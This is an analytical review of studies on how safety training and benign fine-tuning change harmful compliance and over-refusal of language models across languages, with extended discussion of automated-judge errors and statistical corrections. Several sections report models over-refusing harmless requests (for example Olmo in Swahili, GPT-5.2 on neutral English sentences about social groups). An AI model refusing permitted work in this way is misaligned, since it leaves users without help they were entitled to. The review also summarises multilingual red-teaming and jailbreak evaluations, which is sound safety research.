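A group could have both a smaller Safety Gain and a higher Safety Cost than English speakers. Yoon and colleagues call this a *double penalty* and write that most non-English languages suffer it. Their own figures put 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language in that category:

| Compared with English | Higher cost | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gain | 9 (double penalty) | 5 |
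| Larger gain | 4 | 2 |

The differences in gain are also small. For Gemma-3 in Arabic, harmful compliance was 84.4% for the control and 8.3% for the safety-trained model, a gain of 76.2 points, compared with 78.4 in English. Because the benchmark contains 315 harmful requests, this 2.2-point shortfall has a margin of about ±7. The largest shortfall, for Korean on Qwen3, is 7.0 points with a margin of ±8. None of the 20 differences in gain exceeds its margin, so the study has good evidence that safety training had greater drawbacks on two models, but hardly any that it protected non-English users less.

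Some groups were still less safe. The finished Llama model complied with 16.2% of harmful requests in Vietnamese and 7.9% in English, a difference well outside the margin of error. But the Llama control was already 4.4 points worse in Vietnamese, so about half of the finished model's gap existed without the safety behaviour. The rest is too small to distinguish from chance.

An update can also give one group most of the safety improvement and most of the drawbacks. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained several open models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages and tested them in 60. The table shows three of these models before and after two rounds of training.

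| Model | Harmful compliance, English | Harmful compliance, other languages | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 5.5% → 0.9% | 10.3% → 1.4% | 20.8% → 6.2% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% → 0.2% | 15.9% → 2.0% | 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.3% → 0.3% | 21.5% → 2.9% | 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.7% → 19.8% |

All three models became safer, and the improvement outside English was larger for Olmo and Llama. Olmo did best on harmful compliance, but its over-refusal rose by 17 points outside English and did not rise in English. In Swahili, its harmful compliance fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, while over-refusal rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Over-refusal started so low because, before safety training, the model refused very few Swahili requests, harmful or not.

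The exact over-refusal rates are uncertain because human raters agreed that a supposedly harmless prompt was harmless only 65% of the time. The results also show the effect of the whole update, but not how much of it came from the safety examples. Nearly three quarters of the first round's training mix was general instruction data, and Neuwinger and colleagues trained no control on that data alone.

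### Losses without a refusal

Refusals explain much of the Safety Cost on the most borderline prompts. Gemma-3 refused 53% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts in Vietnamese and 22% in English. This 31-point gap is almost the same as the 30-point gap in Safety Cost between the two languages.

The result was different on XSTest, where Gemma-3 refused fewer prompts in Korean (11%) than in English (15%), but the disadvantage from safety training was 17 points larger in Korean. Counting only refusals would have made Korean speakers look slightly better off. To find out what else had changed, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the judge's reasons for its choice in the pairs where both models had answered. The most common reasons were that the better answer was more practical or more comprehensive, followed by accuracy and clarity.

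That ranking partly reflects the judge's instructions, which told GPT-5-mini to favour informative answers and look for missing information. When a user asked how to test security cameras, for example, the safety-trained Qwen2.5 listed ten sound steps and its control listed fourteen. GPT-5-mini slightly preferred the longer list, which also covered camera movement, alarms and record-keeping. The four extra steps are a minor benefit, and one pair of answers can't show that safety training removed them.

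The gaps might only reflect a preference by the judge for long answers, so Yoon and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs of similar length, about two thirds of the total. The average gap shrank from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma-3, from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5 and from −10.3 to −5.9 for Qwen3. With about 200 pairs per language, the margin grows to ±10 points, and only six of the 20 gaps exceed it, all five for Gemma-3 and the one for Thai on Qwen2.5. This test is probably too strict. Safety training can itself shorten answers, most obviously by turning them into refusals, so discarding pairs of unequal length also discards part of the loss.

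### Two models that differ in 20,000 examples

Researchers can avoid an approximate control by training two models from the same starting point and varying only the update. Yoon and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model with no instruction training. They trained both versions, or *matched checkpoints*, on the same 60,000 instructions, divided equally among the six languages. They added 20,000 ordinary instructions in the same languages to one version's training mix and 20,000 English safety examples, based on a published recipe, to the other's. The first version was trained without safety data, so it had no refusal training to remove.

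The table compares the Safety Cost of this pair with that of the released Qwen3-32B and its control. It omits Korean because the small models often produced garbled Korean text.

| Language | Matched Qwen3-8B models | Released Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |
| Average outside English | 41.6% | 47.9% |

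The measured loss of helpfulness was highest in English, 16 points above the average for the other four languages and at least 14 points above each of them, well over the margin of ±8. The safety examples made answers less helpful in English, where this measure is above 50%, and more helpful in the other four languages, where it is below 50%. Gail and Simon's test for such reversals gives a p-value of about 0.03 if we treat the languages as independent.

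The two versions differ in slightly more than safety training. The ordinary instructions were multilingual and the safety examples were all in English, so the safety-trained version had less practice in the other languages. Less practice should have made its answers in those languages worse, so it can't easily explain why the judge preferred them. A more serious limitation is that the researchers trained each version only once, so the margin of ±8 covers the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs.

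Yoon and colleagues attribute the result to Qwen3's weak safety behaviour outside English. If the model does not become more cautious in Thai, Thai speakers lose no helpfulness, but they remain exposed to harmful answers. The experiment was meant to test whether two different kinds of control would give the same picture for the Qwen3 family, not to reproduce the gaps of Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. With both controls, English lost the most helpfulness. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because all four gaps in each column depend on one English figure. The Chinese results also differ sharply between the columns. The researchers attribute this to extra safety work in Chinese on the released model, but they proposed that explanation after seeing the result.

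The explanation is plausible, but the paper's evidence for it is mixed. On harmful requests, the released Qwen3-32B had a Safety Gain of 72 points in English and 65 to 72 in the other languages, so its safety behaviour was clearly active outside English. If the explanation is right for the matched pair, the English safety examples should have reduced harmful compliance mainly in English. Yoon and colleagues could have checked this directly, but they report no harmful compliance rates for the pair.

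Safety training in English sometimes fails to carry over to other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave English-only safety training to Llama models that had no refusal behaviour. Afterwards, the larger model complied with under 0.1% of harmful requests in English, but 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training in all twelve languages, with twelve times as many examples, reduced the Slovenian and Slovak rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. But in the smaller model, English training alone reduced harmful compliance to about 6% or less in every language. Whether safety carries over can therefore depend on the model, even within one family, so one cannot assume that it failed to carry over in the Qwen3 pair.

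These results don't support a general claim that safety training has greater drawbacks for non-English users. The drawbacks were greater outside English for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, about equal for Llama and smaller for Qwen3, and in the one experiment with controlled training data they were greatest for English speakers. If the researchers' explanation is right, non-English users of Qwen3 face smaller drawbacks only where they are also less protected. An auditor can't infer the direction of the gap from the language alone and has to measure both drawbacks and benefits for each model. Developers can do this best because they have the earlier versions of their models and don't need an approximate control.

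## The same models fine-tuned in nine languages

Yoon and colleagues trained each version of their Qwen3 pair only once, so we can't tell how much the gap between English and Thai might vary if the training were repeated. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, ran every training recipe three times. They fine-tuned six small models on harmless data in nine languages and measured how often the models fulfilled harmful requests.

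The study used ordinary fine-tuning rather than safety training. It shows how far safety behaviour can drift by accident, for example when a company adapts a model for customers in Brazil, but not how a safety update affects speakers of different languages. Such drift is still relevant to safety updates, because they usually include ordinary training data as well.

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 English instructions with answers, and checked by hand that none concerned safety. They translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer, using LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They ran each combination of model and language three times with different *seeds*,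 the numbers that determine a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Six models, nine languages, three seeds and two lengths of training make 324 tuned models. The six originals and 27 variants with other settings bring the total to 357.

Each tuned model responded to the 440 harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 topics, in both English and its tuning language. An automated judge scored the responses. The results below are averages over the three seeds for models trained for one pass through the data.

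### Harmless data, less safe models

The table shows harmful compliance before and after tuning for the smallest model of each family.

| Model | Tuning language | Tested in English | Tested in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | (the same) |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | (the same) |
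| | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | (the same) |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Gemma-3-1B became much more compliant with harmful requests after tuning in every language except Irish, where the training translations were poor. Llama-3.2-1B became more compliant in English whatever the tuning language, but its results in the tuning languages were mixed. The Hindi-tuned version showed a crossover interaction, with compliance rising 16 percentage points in English and falling 9 points in Hindi.

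Qwen3-0.6B refused more requests after fine-tuning, including harmless ones, so the change didn't make it safer in any useful sense. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training damaged the model. When they trained models for five rounds instead of one, harmful compliance often dropped to zero because the models had stopped working properly.

The larger models changed less than the smaller ones, and in different ways. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English after tuning in any of the nine languages, but it became more compliant in the tuning language only when that language was English, Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish. Gemma-3-4B barely changed after English tuning. After tuning in other languages, it generally refused more harmful requests in English but became much more compliant in the tuning language. The Portuguese-tuned version fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in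 Portuguese as the original model. An auditor who tested the Gemma versions only in English would have concluded that most of them had become safer.

Changes in general ability were also an unreliable warning sign. As harmful compliance rose, scores on a short knowledge test fell for Llama-3.2-1B but rose for Gemma-3-1B.

### Safety training in English, tested in Italian

Safety training itself can also have uneven results. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) compared safety training in English alone with training in English and Italian, using small models from the same three families, and tested the models in both languages. Most were less safe in Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian data didn't reliably fix this, because the bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods.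 Changing the instructions in the prompt, without any training, was generally effective.

English-only training did carry over to Italian when Krasnodębska and colleagues trained Llama models that had no refusal behaviour. Harmful compliance in Italian fell from 64.3% to 2.9% in the smaller model and from 66.7% to 3.7% in the larger one. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Models that comply with about 65% of harmful requests have much more room to improve than models that already refuse most of them, which can easily get worse. The training methods also differed, since Wu and Brandao trained models to imitate good answers, while Krasnodębska and colleagues trained them to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

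The choice of test prompts can also determine whether training seems to have made a model less safe in a language. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), safety training of Qwen3-8B cut harmful compliance on the MultiJail benchmark from 14.0% to 6.0% in Italian but raised it from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese. Neither language was in the training data. On the study's second benchmark, the Javanese rate did not rise. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar discrepancy for Llama-3.1-8B. After standard safety training, its harmful compliance in Swahili fell from 48.6% to 17.3% on one benchmark but rose slightly on MultiJail, from 37.8% to 39.4%. A rise of 1.6 points on MultiJail's 315 prompts is well within chance, but the two results clearly differ on whether Swahili speakers gained much.

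### Prompts and training runs

A score can vary because the auditor happened to pick these prompts, and because the developer happened to get this training run. The standard errors in the earlier sections cover only the prompts. For the average of R runs on the same n prompts, the standard error is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n + v/R)

where p is the rate and v is the variance of the rate between runs. Extra prompts shrink only the first term.

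Suppose a fine-tuning recipe produces models that comply with 40% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. Three runs on 440 prompts then give a standard error of 3.7 points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce it to 3.0, and nine runs on the original 440 prompts would reduce it to 2.9. Testing one model on thousands of prompts measures that model precisely, but doesn't show how other models trained with the same recipe would behave.

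Whether an auditor needs repeated training runs depends on the claim. One run is enough to claim that a particular released model is worse for Bengali speakers, because users will only interact with that model. A claim about a recipe, such as "tuning in Portuguese weakens refusals", covers models that nobody has trained yet, so its sample size is the number of runs. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained their smaller model on one language at a time. English training gave the lowest harmful compliance across languages, and Latvian and Lithuanian the highest. Each language had only one run, so part of that ranking could be due to chance.

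Three runs are better than one but still very few. Even if a recipe had no effect on average, all three would move in the same direction a quarter of the time. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the variation between runs, so a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 4.30, from the t-distribution, instead of the usual 1.96, which assumes that the variation is well known. If the runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval for their average is ±12 points rather than ±6.

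Gemma-3-1B's increases of 25 to 47 points in the table would exceed a margin of that size, but smaller differences might not. Llama-3.2-1B reached 49.5% in English after Portuguese tuning and 38.4% after English tuning, a difference of 11.1 points. With three runs of each recipe and a standard deviation of 5 points, a difference has to exceed 11.3 points to be significant. Reducing that threshold to 5 points would take nine runs of each.

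The results also involve 102 comparisons with the original models, because each of the six models has nine results in English, one for each tuning language, and eight more in the other tuning languages. If tuning had no effect, tests at the 5% level would still produce about five significant changes. If an auditor instead applied the multiplier of 1.96 to three runs, and variation between runs were the only source of error, the false positive rate would be 19% per test, which would produce about 19 false positives on average.

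False positives would also tend to come in clusters, because all nine English results for a model are compared with the same measurement of the original. This doesn't undermine the study's main finding, since many of the changes are far too large to be due to chance. But a single modest change, such as an 8-point rise after Danish tuning, is not enough to support a theory.

A more fragile secondary finding is the correlation between how much text exists online in a language and how much compliance rose after tuning in it. Hawkins and colleagues ran 12 tests for this correlation, one for each model in each test setting, and two were significant before correction, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.035. Holm's procedure for 12 tests requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0042, so neither remains significant. If the correction covers only the six tests in the tuning languages, the limit is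 0.0083, and the result with the smaller p-value remains significant.

### Ratios and differences

According to Hawkins and colleagues, tuning in another language usually has a larger effect than tuning in English. They measure the effect by dividing the harmful compliance rate after tuning by the rate before. In two thirds of cases, this ratio was higher for models tuned and tested in another language than for models tuned and tested in English. But as they note, models usually started with lower harmful compliance outside English, and a low starting rate makes a large ratio easier to reach.

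For Gemma-3-1B, harmful compliance rose more in English when measured in percentage points, but more in Hindi when measured as a ratio. Fine-tuning in English raised harmful compliance in English from 30.2% to 65.5%, an increase of 35.3 points, or a factor of 2.2. Fine-tuning in Hindi raised it in Hindi from 16.6% to 42.0%, an increase of 25.4 points, or a factor of 2.5.

That comparison is between two different tuned models. The next table compares the same tuned model in English and in its tuning language to show uneven effects.

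| Tuned model | Change in English | Change in tuning language | Ratio in English | Ratio in tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | +41.8 points | +42.6 points | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | +46.6 points | +25.4 points | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | +15.0 points | +12.6 points | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Fine-tuning Gemma in Portuguese had almost the same effect in both languages when measured in points, but a larger effect in Portuguese when measured as a ratio. With Hindi tuning, the ratios are equal but the changes in points differ by 21. An auditor who chose the scale after seeing the results could report an uneven effect for either model, or for neither.

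Ratios also depend on whether the auditor counts failures or successes. The Hindi-tuned Gemma's harmful compliance grew by the same factor in both languages. But the share of harmful requests it did not fulfil fell by two thirds in English, from 69.8% to 23.2%, and by less than a third in Hindi, from 83.4% to 58.0%. The change in percentage points is the same either way, apart from its sign.

A ratio can still be useful because it shows how much worse things became for people who were previously well protected, but alone it gives little information about the amount of harm. "Four times as many" could mean a rise from 2% to 8% or from 20% to 80%, so an auditor who reports a ratio should report the rates alongside it.

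The strength of the training can also reverse the result. Hawkins and colleagues repeated some runs with the added parameters scaled down to a quarter of their usual weight. In these weaker runs, Hindi tuning raised Gemma-3-1B's harmful compliance from 30.2% to 44.8% in English and from 16.6% to 43.3% in Hindi, so the increase was 12 points larger in Hindi. In the stronger runs, the increase was 21 points larger in English, because compliance in English was higher than in the weaker runs while compliance in Hindi was about the same. The choice of prompts gives each of these figures a standard error of only about 4 points, but variation between runs adds to that uncertainty. A claim that Hindi tuning harms Hindi speakers more would need to specify the training settings.

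### Why safety carries over unevenly

A high rate of harmful answers in one language can have several causes. For example, the model may not recognise the request as harmful, or it may recognise the harm and still not refuse. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single attack success rate mixes such factors and so hides the cause of a failure. Two studies from August 2026 examined the models' internals instead and give different accounts.

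Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, argue that models represent harm largely separately in each language. A model turns every prompt into long lists of numbers, its *hidden states*. The researchers averaged these for harmful English prompts and for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, r, is the *refusal direction*, so called because earlier research found that moving a model's hidden states along such a direction makes it refuse more or less. They calculated the same difference, s, in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

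retained share = (s · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in another language move the hidden states as far along the English direction as harmful prompts in English do, and 0% would mean no movement along it. Across three models and four languages, 11 of the 12 shares were between −7% and 9%. The other, for Swahili in a Llama model, was 27%.

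Native speakers also rewrote the translated prompts to fit local culture. These prompts produced almost the same differences as the literal translations, so unfamiliar cultural content is unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers conclude that the models recognize the harmful content but don't connect it to the refusal they learned in English.

Their evidence is correlational, and their data on behaviour fit the theory poorly. Hausa had some of the weakest links to the English direction, but the models were more likely to begin a standard refusal in Hausa (3.6%) than in the other three languages (about 0.2% each). The models also wrote Twi and Amharic so badly that poor command of these languages may explain part of the failure.

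Miao and colleagues argue that languages do share some of the mechanism behind refusals. They looked for *safety neurons*, individual units that matter when a model refuses harmful requests but not when it answers harmless ones, and traced the pathways connecting them from layer to layer. A small fraction of these pathways was common to English and another language. Unlike Oppong and colleagues, they then intervened on the models, replacing the activity in the shared pathways with its average level on harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, compliance with harmful requests in languages other than English rose from 32.5% to 91.7%, whereas doing the same to an equal number of random pathways left it at 32.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 31.4% to 52.7% when the shared pathways were replaced.

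This is stronger evidence because it shows that refusal in other languages depends on something also used in English. Oddly, disabling all of a language's safety pathways in Qwen3-8B raised harmful compliance less (to 82.7%) than disabling only the shared part, so their effects can't simply add up.

Miao and colleagues also trained only the pathways the model uses to refuse in English, under 1% of its parameters. On MultiJail, this cut Llama's average harmful compliance from 31.9% to 5.0%. Training an equal number of random pathways cut it to 9.0%, so most of the benefit in Llama didn't depend on which pathways were trained. In Qwen3-8B, most of it did, since the rate fell from 28.1% to 8.3% with the chosen pathways but only to 26.9% with random ones.

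Both accounts may be right, for different languages. Miao and colleagues found that languages with more shared pathways were safer to begin with, and Twi, Hausa and Amharic, which they did not test, may have very few of these pathways. Swahili is the only non-English language in both studies. It kept 27% of the English direction in one Llama model, yet Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled almost half of the harmful Swahili requests on one of Miao and colleagues' benchmarks, so a partial link to English apparently gives only some protection.

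Disabling shared pathways would reveal little in Twi, because the models already rarely refuse in Twi. A better experiment would strengthen the English pathways without using Twi data and count refusals of harmful Twi requests before and after. In a similar experiment with easier languages, Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of Gemma-2-9B's safety training. Harmful compliance in the omitted languages still fell from an average of 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. If strengthening the English pathways did not increase refusals in Twi, that would support Oppong and colleagues' account, and developers would probably need safety data in Twi itself.

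## A ten-language test by government institutes: errors of translation and scoring

Yoon and colleagues had one language model translate their prompts and another score the answers. Hawkins and colleagues also used an automated judge. If a judge misses more harmful answers in Hindi than in English, or a translation turns a harmful request into a harmless one, an audit can show an uneven effect that doesn't exist. Several governments' AI safety institutes looked for both kinds of error by having people check the answers in ten languages.

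### Two models, ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The institutes took 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions) and produced over 6,000 new translations in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts in early 2025. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and human annotators then rated the same answers.

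Annotators rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. (The institutes don't reveal which model is which.) Acceptability in every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. The differences depended heavily on the type of harm. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili only about 50% of answers were acceptable for at least one model. Protection of intellectual property was generally strongest. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, by up to 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In French, the overall gap with English was only about 1 point, because better results on private information offset worse ones on jailbreaking.

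These are all static gaps, so they can't show what safety training did in any language. They come from a single run per language, though trial runs in English and Japanese gave similar results. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi and Telugu had one each. In Korea, the four reviewers sometimes disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

### Where the judge and the annotators disagreed

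The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on 5% or less. The true figures may be higher, because annotators in at least Japan could see the judge's verdicts and may have deferred to them. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early statement about the exercise, the automated scores had looked fairly similar across languages until people reviewed them.

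The judge and the annotator disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The answer mentioned possible legal problems but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the annotator did not.

The Japanese results show which way the judge errs, which a rate of disagreement does not. On 400 prompts, annotators found 81 unacceptable answers from one model and 30 from the other. The judge flagged 41 of the 81 and 11 of the 30, and it never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted. If the second model had been an update of the first, the true rate of unacceptable answers would have fallen by 12.8 points, from 20.3% to 7.5%. The judge's ratings would have shown a fall of 7.5 points, from 10.3%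 to 2.8%.

A later exercise tested models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages and used two automated judges. The judges disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were more lenient than the annotators in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin.

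In one comparison, the judge and the annotators disagreed about which language a model did better in. The tasks were harmless requests that were easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contained a password. Annotators from Japan's institute found that the model handled 28% of these tasks properly in English and 35% in Japanese, while the judge put the rates at 72% and 48%. With about 25 tasks per language, neither gap is precise, but the judge and the annotators scored the same attempts, so the choice of tasks can't explain their disagreement.

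### How scoring errors mimic an uneven effect

Suppose an update halves harmful compliance in each of two languages, from 20% to 10%. The judge detects 95% of harmful answers in one language and 70% in the other, and never flags a harmless answer.

| | True rate | Share caught | Measured rate | Measured fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 20% → 10% | 95% | 19% → 9.5% | 9.5 |
| Language B | 20% → 10% | 70% | 14% → 7% | 7.0 |

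In the audit, the update appears to help Language B 2.5 points less than the other language, although it helped both equally. The new model also appears safer in Language B, at 7% against 9.5%, although the true rates are the same.

More generally, if a judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

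measured change = (s − f) × true change

The second line holds only if s and f are the same before and after the update. In that case, false alarms raise both measured rates and shrink the change between them.

A larger sample makes this problem worse. The false difference of 2.5 points is less than one standard error with 500 prompts per rate, but almost four standard errors with 10,000, where the interaction test gives a p-value of about 0.0001. Measuring the change as a ratio would help here, because both measured rates fall by half, but not if the judge also produces false alarms.

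An update can also change the judge's accuracy. Suppose harmful compliance in Language B stays at 20%, but the new version opens its harmful answers with a warning. If the judge now catches 50% of them instead of 70%, the measured rate falls from 14% to 10% with no real improvement. This is a realistic risk because warnings often misled the institutes' judge. An auditor therefore has to check the judge's accuracy in every language and for both versions of the model.

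### Correcting the judge with human labels

Having people label a sample of answers and reporting how well the judge agrees with them, the usual check, isn't enough, because a judge can agree with people on most answers and still miss many unacceptable ones. For the first Japanese model, the judge and annotators agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 90% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.62, which is conventionally considered "substantial", yet the judge missed half of the unacceptable answers.

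In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because such a judge has little random error, so its small systematic errors easily reach statistical significance.

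A better use of the human labels is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the method accepts that the judge is biased, measures the bias on a small set of human labels and subtracts it. For each language and each version of the model, the auditor calculates

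corrected rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

For Language B before the update, the judge marks 14% of the unlabelled answers as harmful. On the labelled answers, people mark 20% as harmful and the judge marks 14%, so the corrected rate is 14 + (20 − 14) = 20%. After the update, the judge marks 7% of each set as harmful and people mark 10% of the labelled answers, so the corrected rate is 7 + (10 − 7) = 10%. In practice each figure will vary by chance, but the correction is right on average.

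The standard error is √(J/N + D/n), where J is the variance of the judge's scores on N unlabelled answers and D is the variance of the difference between the human and judge scores on n labelled answers. When the judge seldom differs from people, D is small, so fewer labels are needed for a given precision. The table compares three ways to estimate the uneven effect in the example, where the true value is zero. It assumes 2,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled answers for each of the four rates, and ignores any gain from reusing the same prompts.

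| Method | Average estimate (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 5.0 |
| Judge corrected by human labels | 0 | 2.7 |

The combined method needs 800 human labels in total. To reach the same precision without the judge, the auditor would need about 2,800.

The labelled answers must be a random sample. An auditor who asked people to review only the answers that the judge had flagged would find its false alarms but none of the harmful answers it had missed. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, and as a rule of thumb the squared correlation between judge and human scores should be at least 0.4 for the judge to be worth using. For the two models in the Japanese test, the squared correlation is about 0.45 and 0.35, so the judge meets that threshold for only one of them.

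When the judge raises no false alarms, an older correction divides the measured rate by the share of harmful answers the judge catches (7% / 0.7 = 10%). In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare this correction with prediction-powered inference and identify conditions under which the latter is more precise.

Neither method can correct errors in the human labels, and different people usually label different languages. In the ten-language exercise, a model gave similar answers in French and English to a question about disabling copyright protection. The French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to be harmful, but the English annotator didn't. Stricter labelling in one language can distort the measured difference between languages, just as a faulty judge can, so it's worth having some bilingual annotators score answers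 in both.

### Unintelligible answers that count as safe

Even accurate labels can mislead if they record only whether an answer was harmful. If a model replies to a request for bomb-making instructions with meaningless text, the answer is harmless, but the model hasn't detected the danger. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, call this *incidental non-assistance* and found it often when they tested models in ten African languages. An automated judge scored the language quality of Llama-3.1-8B's answers at 74.1 out of 100 in English but 8.4 in the African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, scored 99.0 and 86.2.

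Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues measured comprehension separately in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026). They gave six models 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of the answers, about 120 for each model and language.

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Yoruba | Harmful answers, Pidgin | Understood in Yoruba |
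|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |

The gaps with English range from 23 points worse in Yoruba for GPT-4o Mini to 35 points better for Aya 101, a model built to cover 101 languages. Seven of the 12 gaps exceed their margins of error and remain significant after Holm's correction. Averaging the six models would make Yoruba look 6.5 points safer than English.

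Most of that apparent safety comes from models that didn't understand the requests. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes just repeated the Yoruba prompt, and Aya produced unrelated stock phrases. Aya understood 68% of the prompts in English and 28% in Yoruba. If all its harmful answers came from prompts it understood, it answered about 88% of those harmfully in English and 89% in Yoruba, and the 35-point gap in harmful answers disappears. That assumption can't be exactly right, because Llama-3.1-8B answered 11% of the Yoruba prompts harmfully but was scored as understanding only 8%. Oddly, GPT-4o Mini was scored as understanding only half of the English prompts, perhaps because annotators counted some short refusals as failures to understand.

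This confusion can distort the measured effect of an update. If Aya's comprehension of Yoruba rose to its English level and nothing else changed, its rate of harmful answers in Yoruba would rise from 25% to about 61%. An audit would record a severe loss of safety, although the model would be no more likely than before to comply with a harmful request it understood. The institutes' annotators suspect that agents resisted some malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English only because they followed Farsi instructions poorly, and that the agents will become less safe as their Farsi improves.

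The opposite error is to overlook a real improvement. When Azime and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on African safety data, many of the unintelligible answers became proper refusals. Counting only harmful answers would miss much of this change, because neither unintelligible answers nor refusals are harmful. An auditor should count all three separately, as Anyanwu and colleagues in effect did.

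### Refusals that appear only in English

Poor comprehension doesn't explain every difference in refusals. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 neutral sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili, and 104 of these over-refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Gemini refused none in either language.

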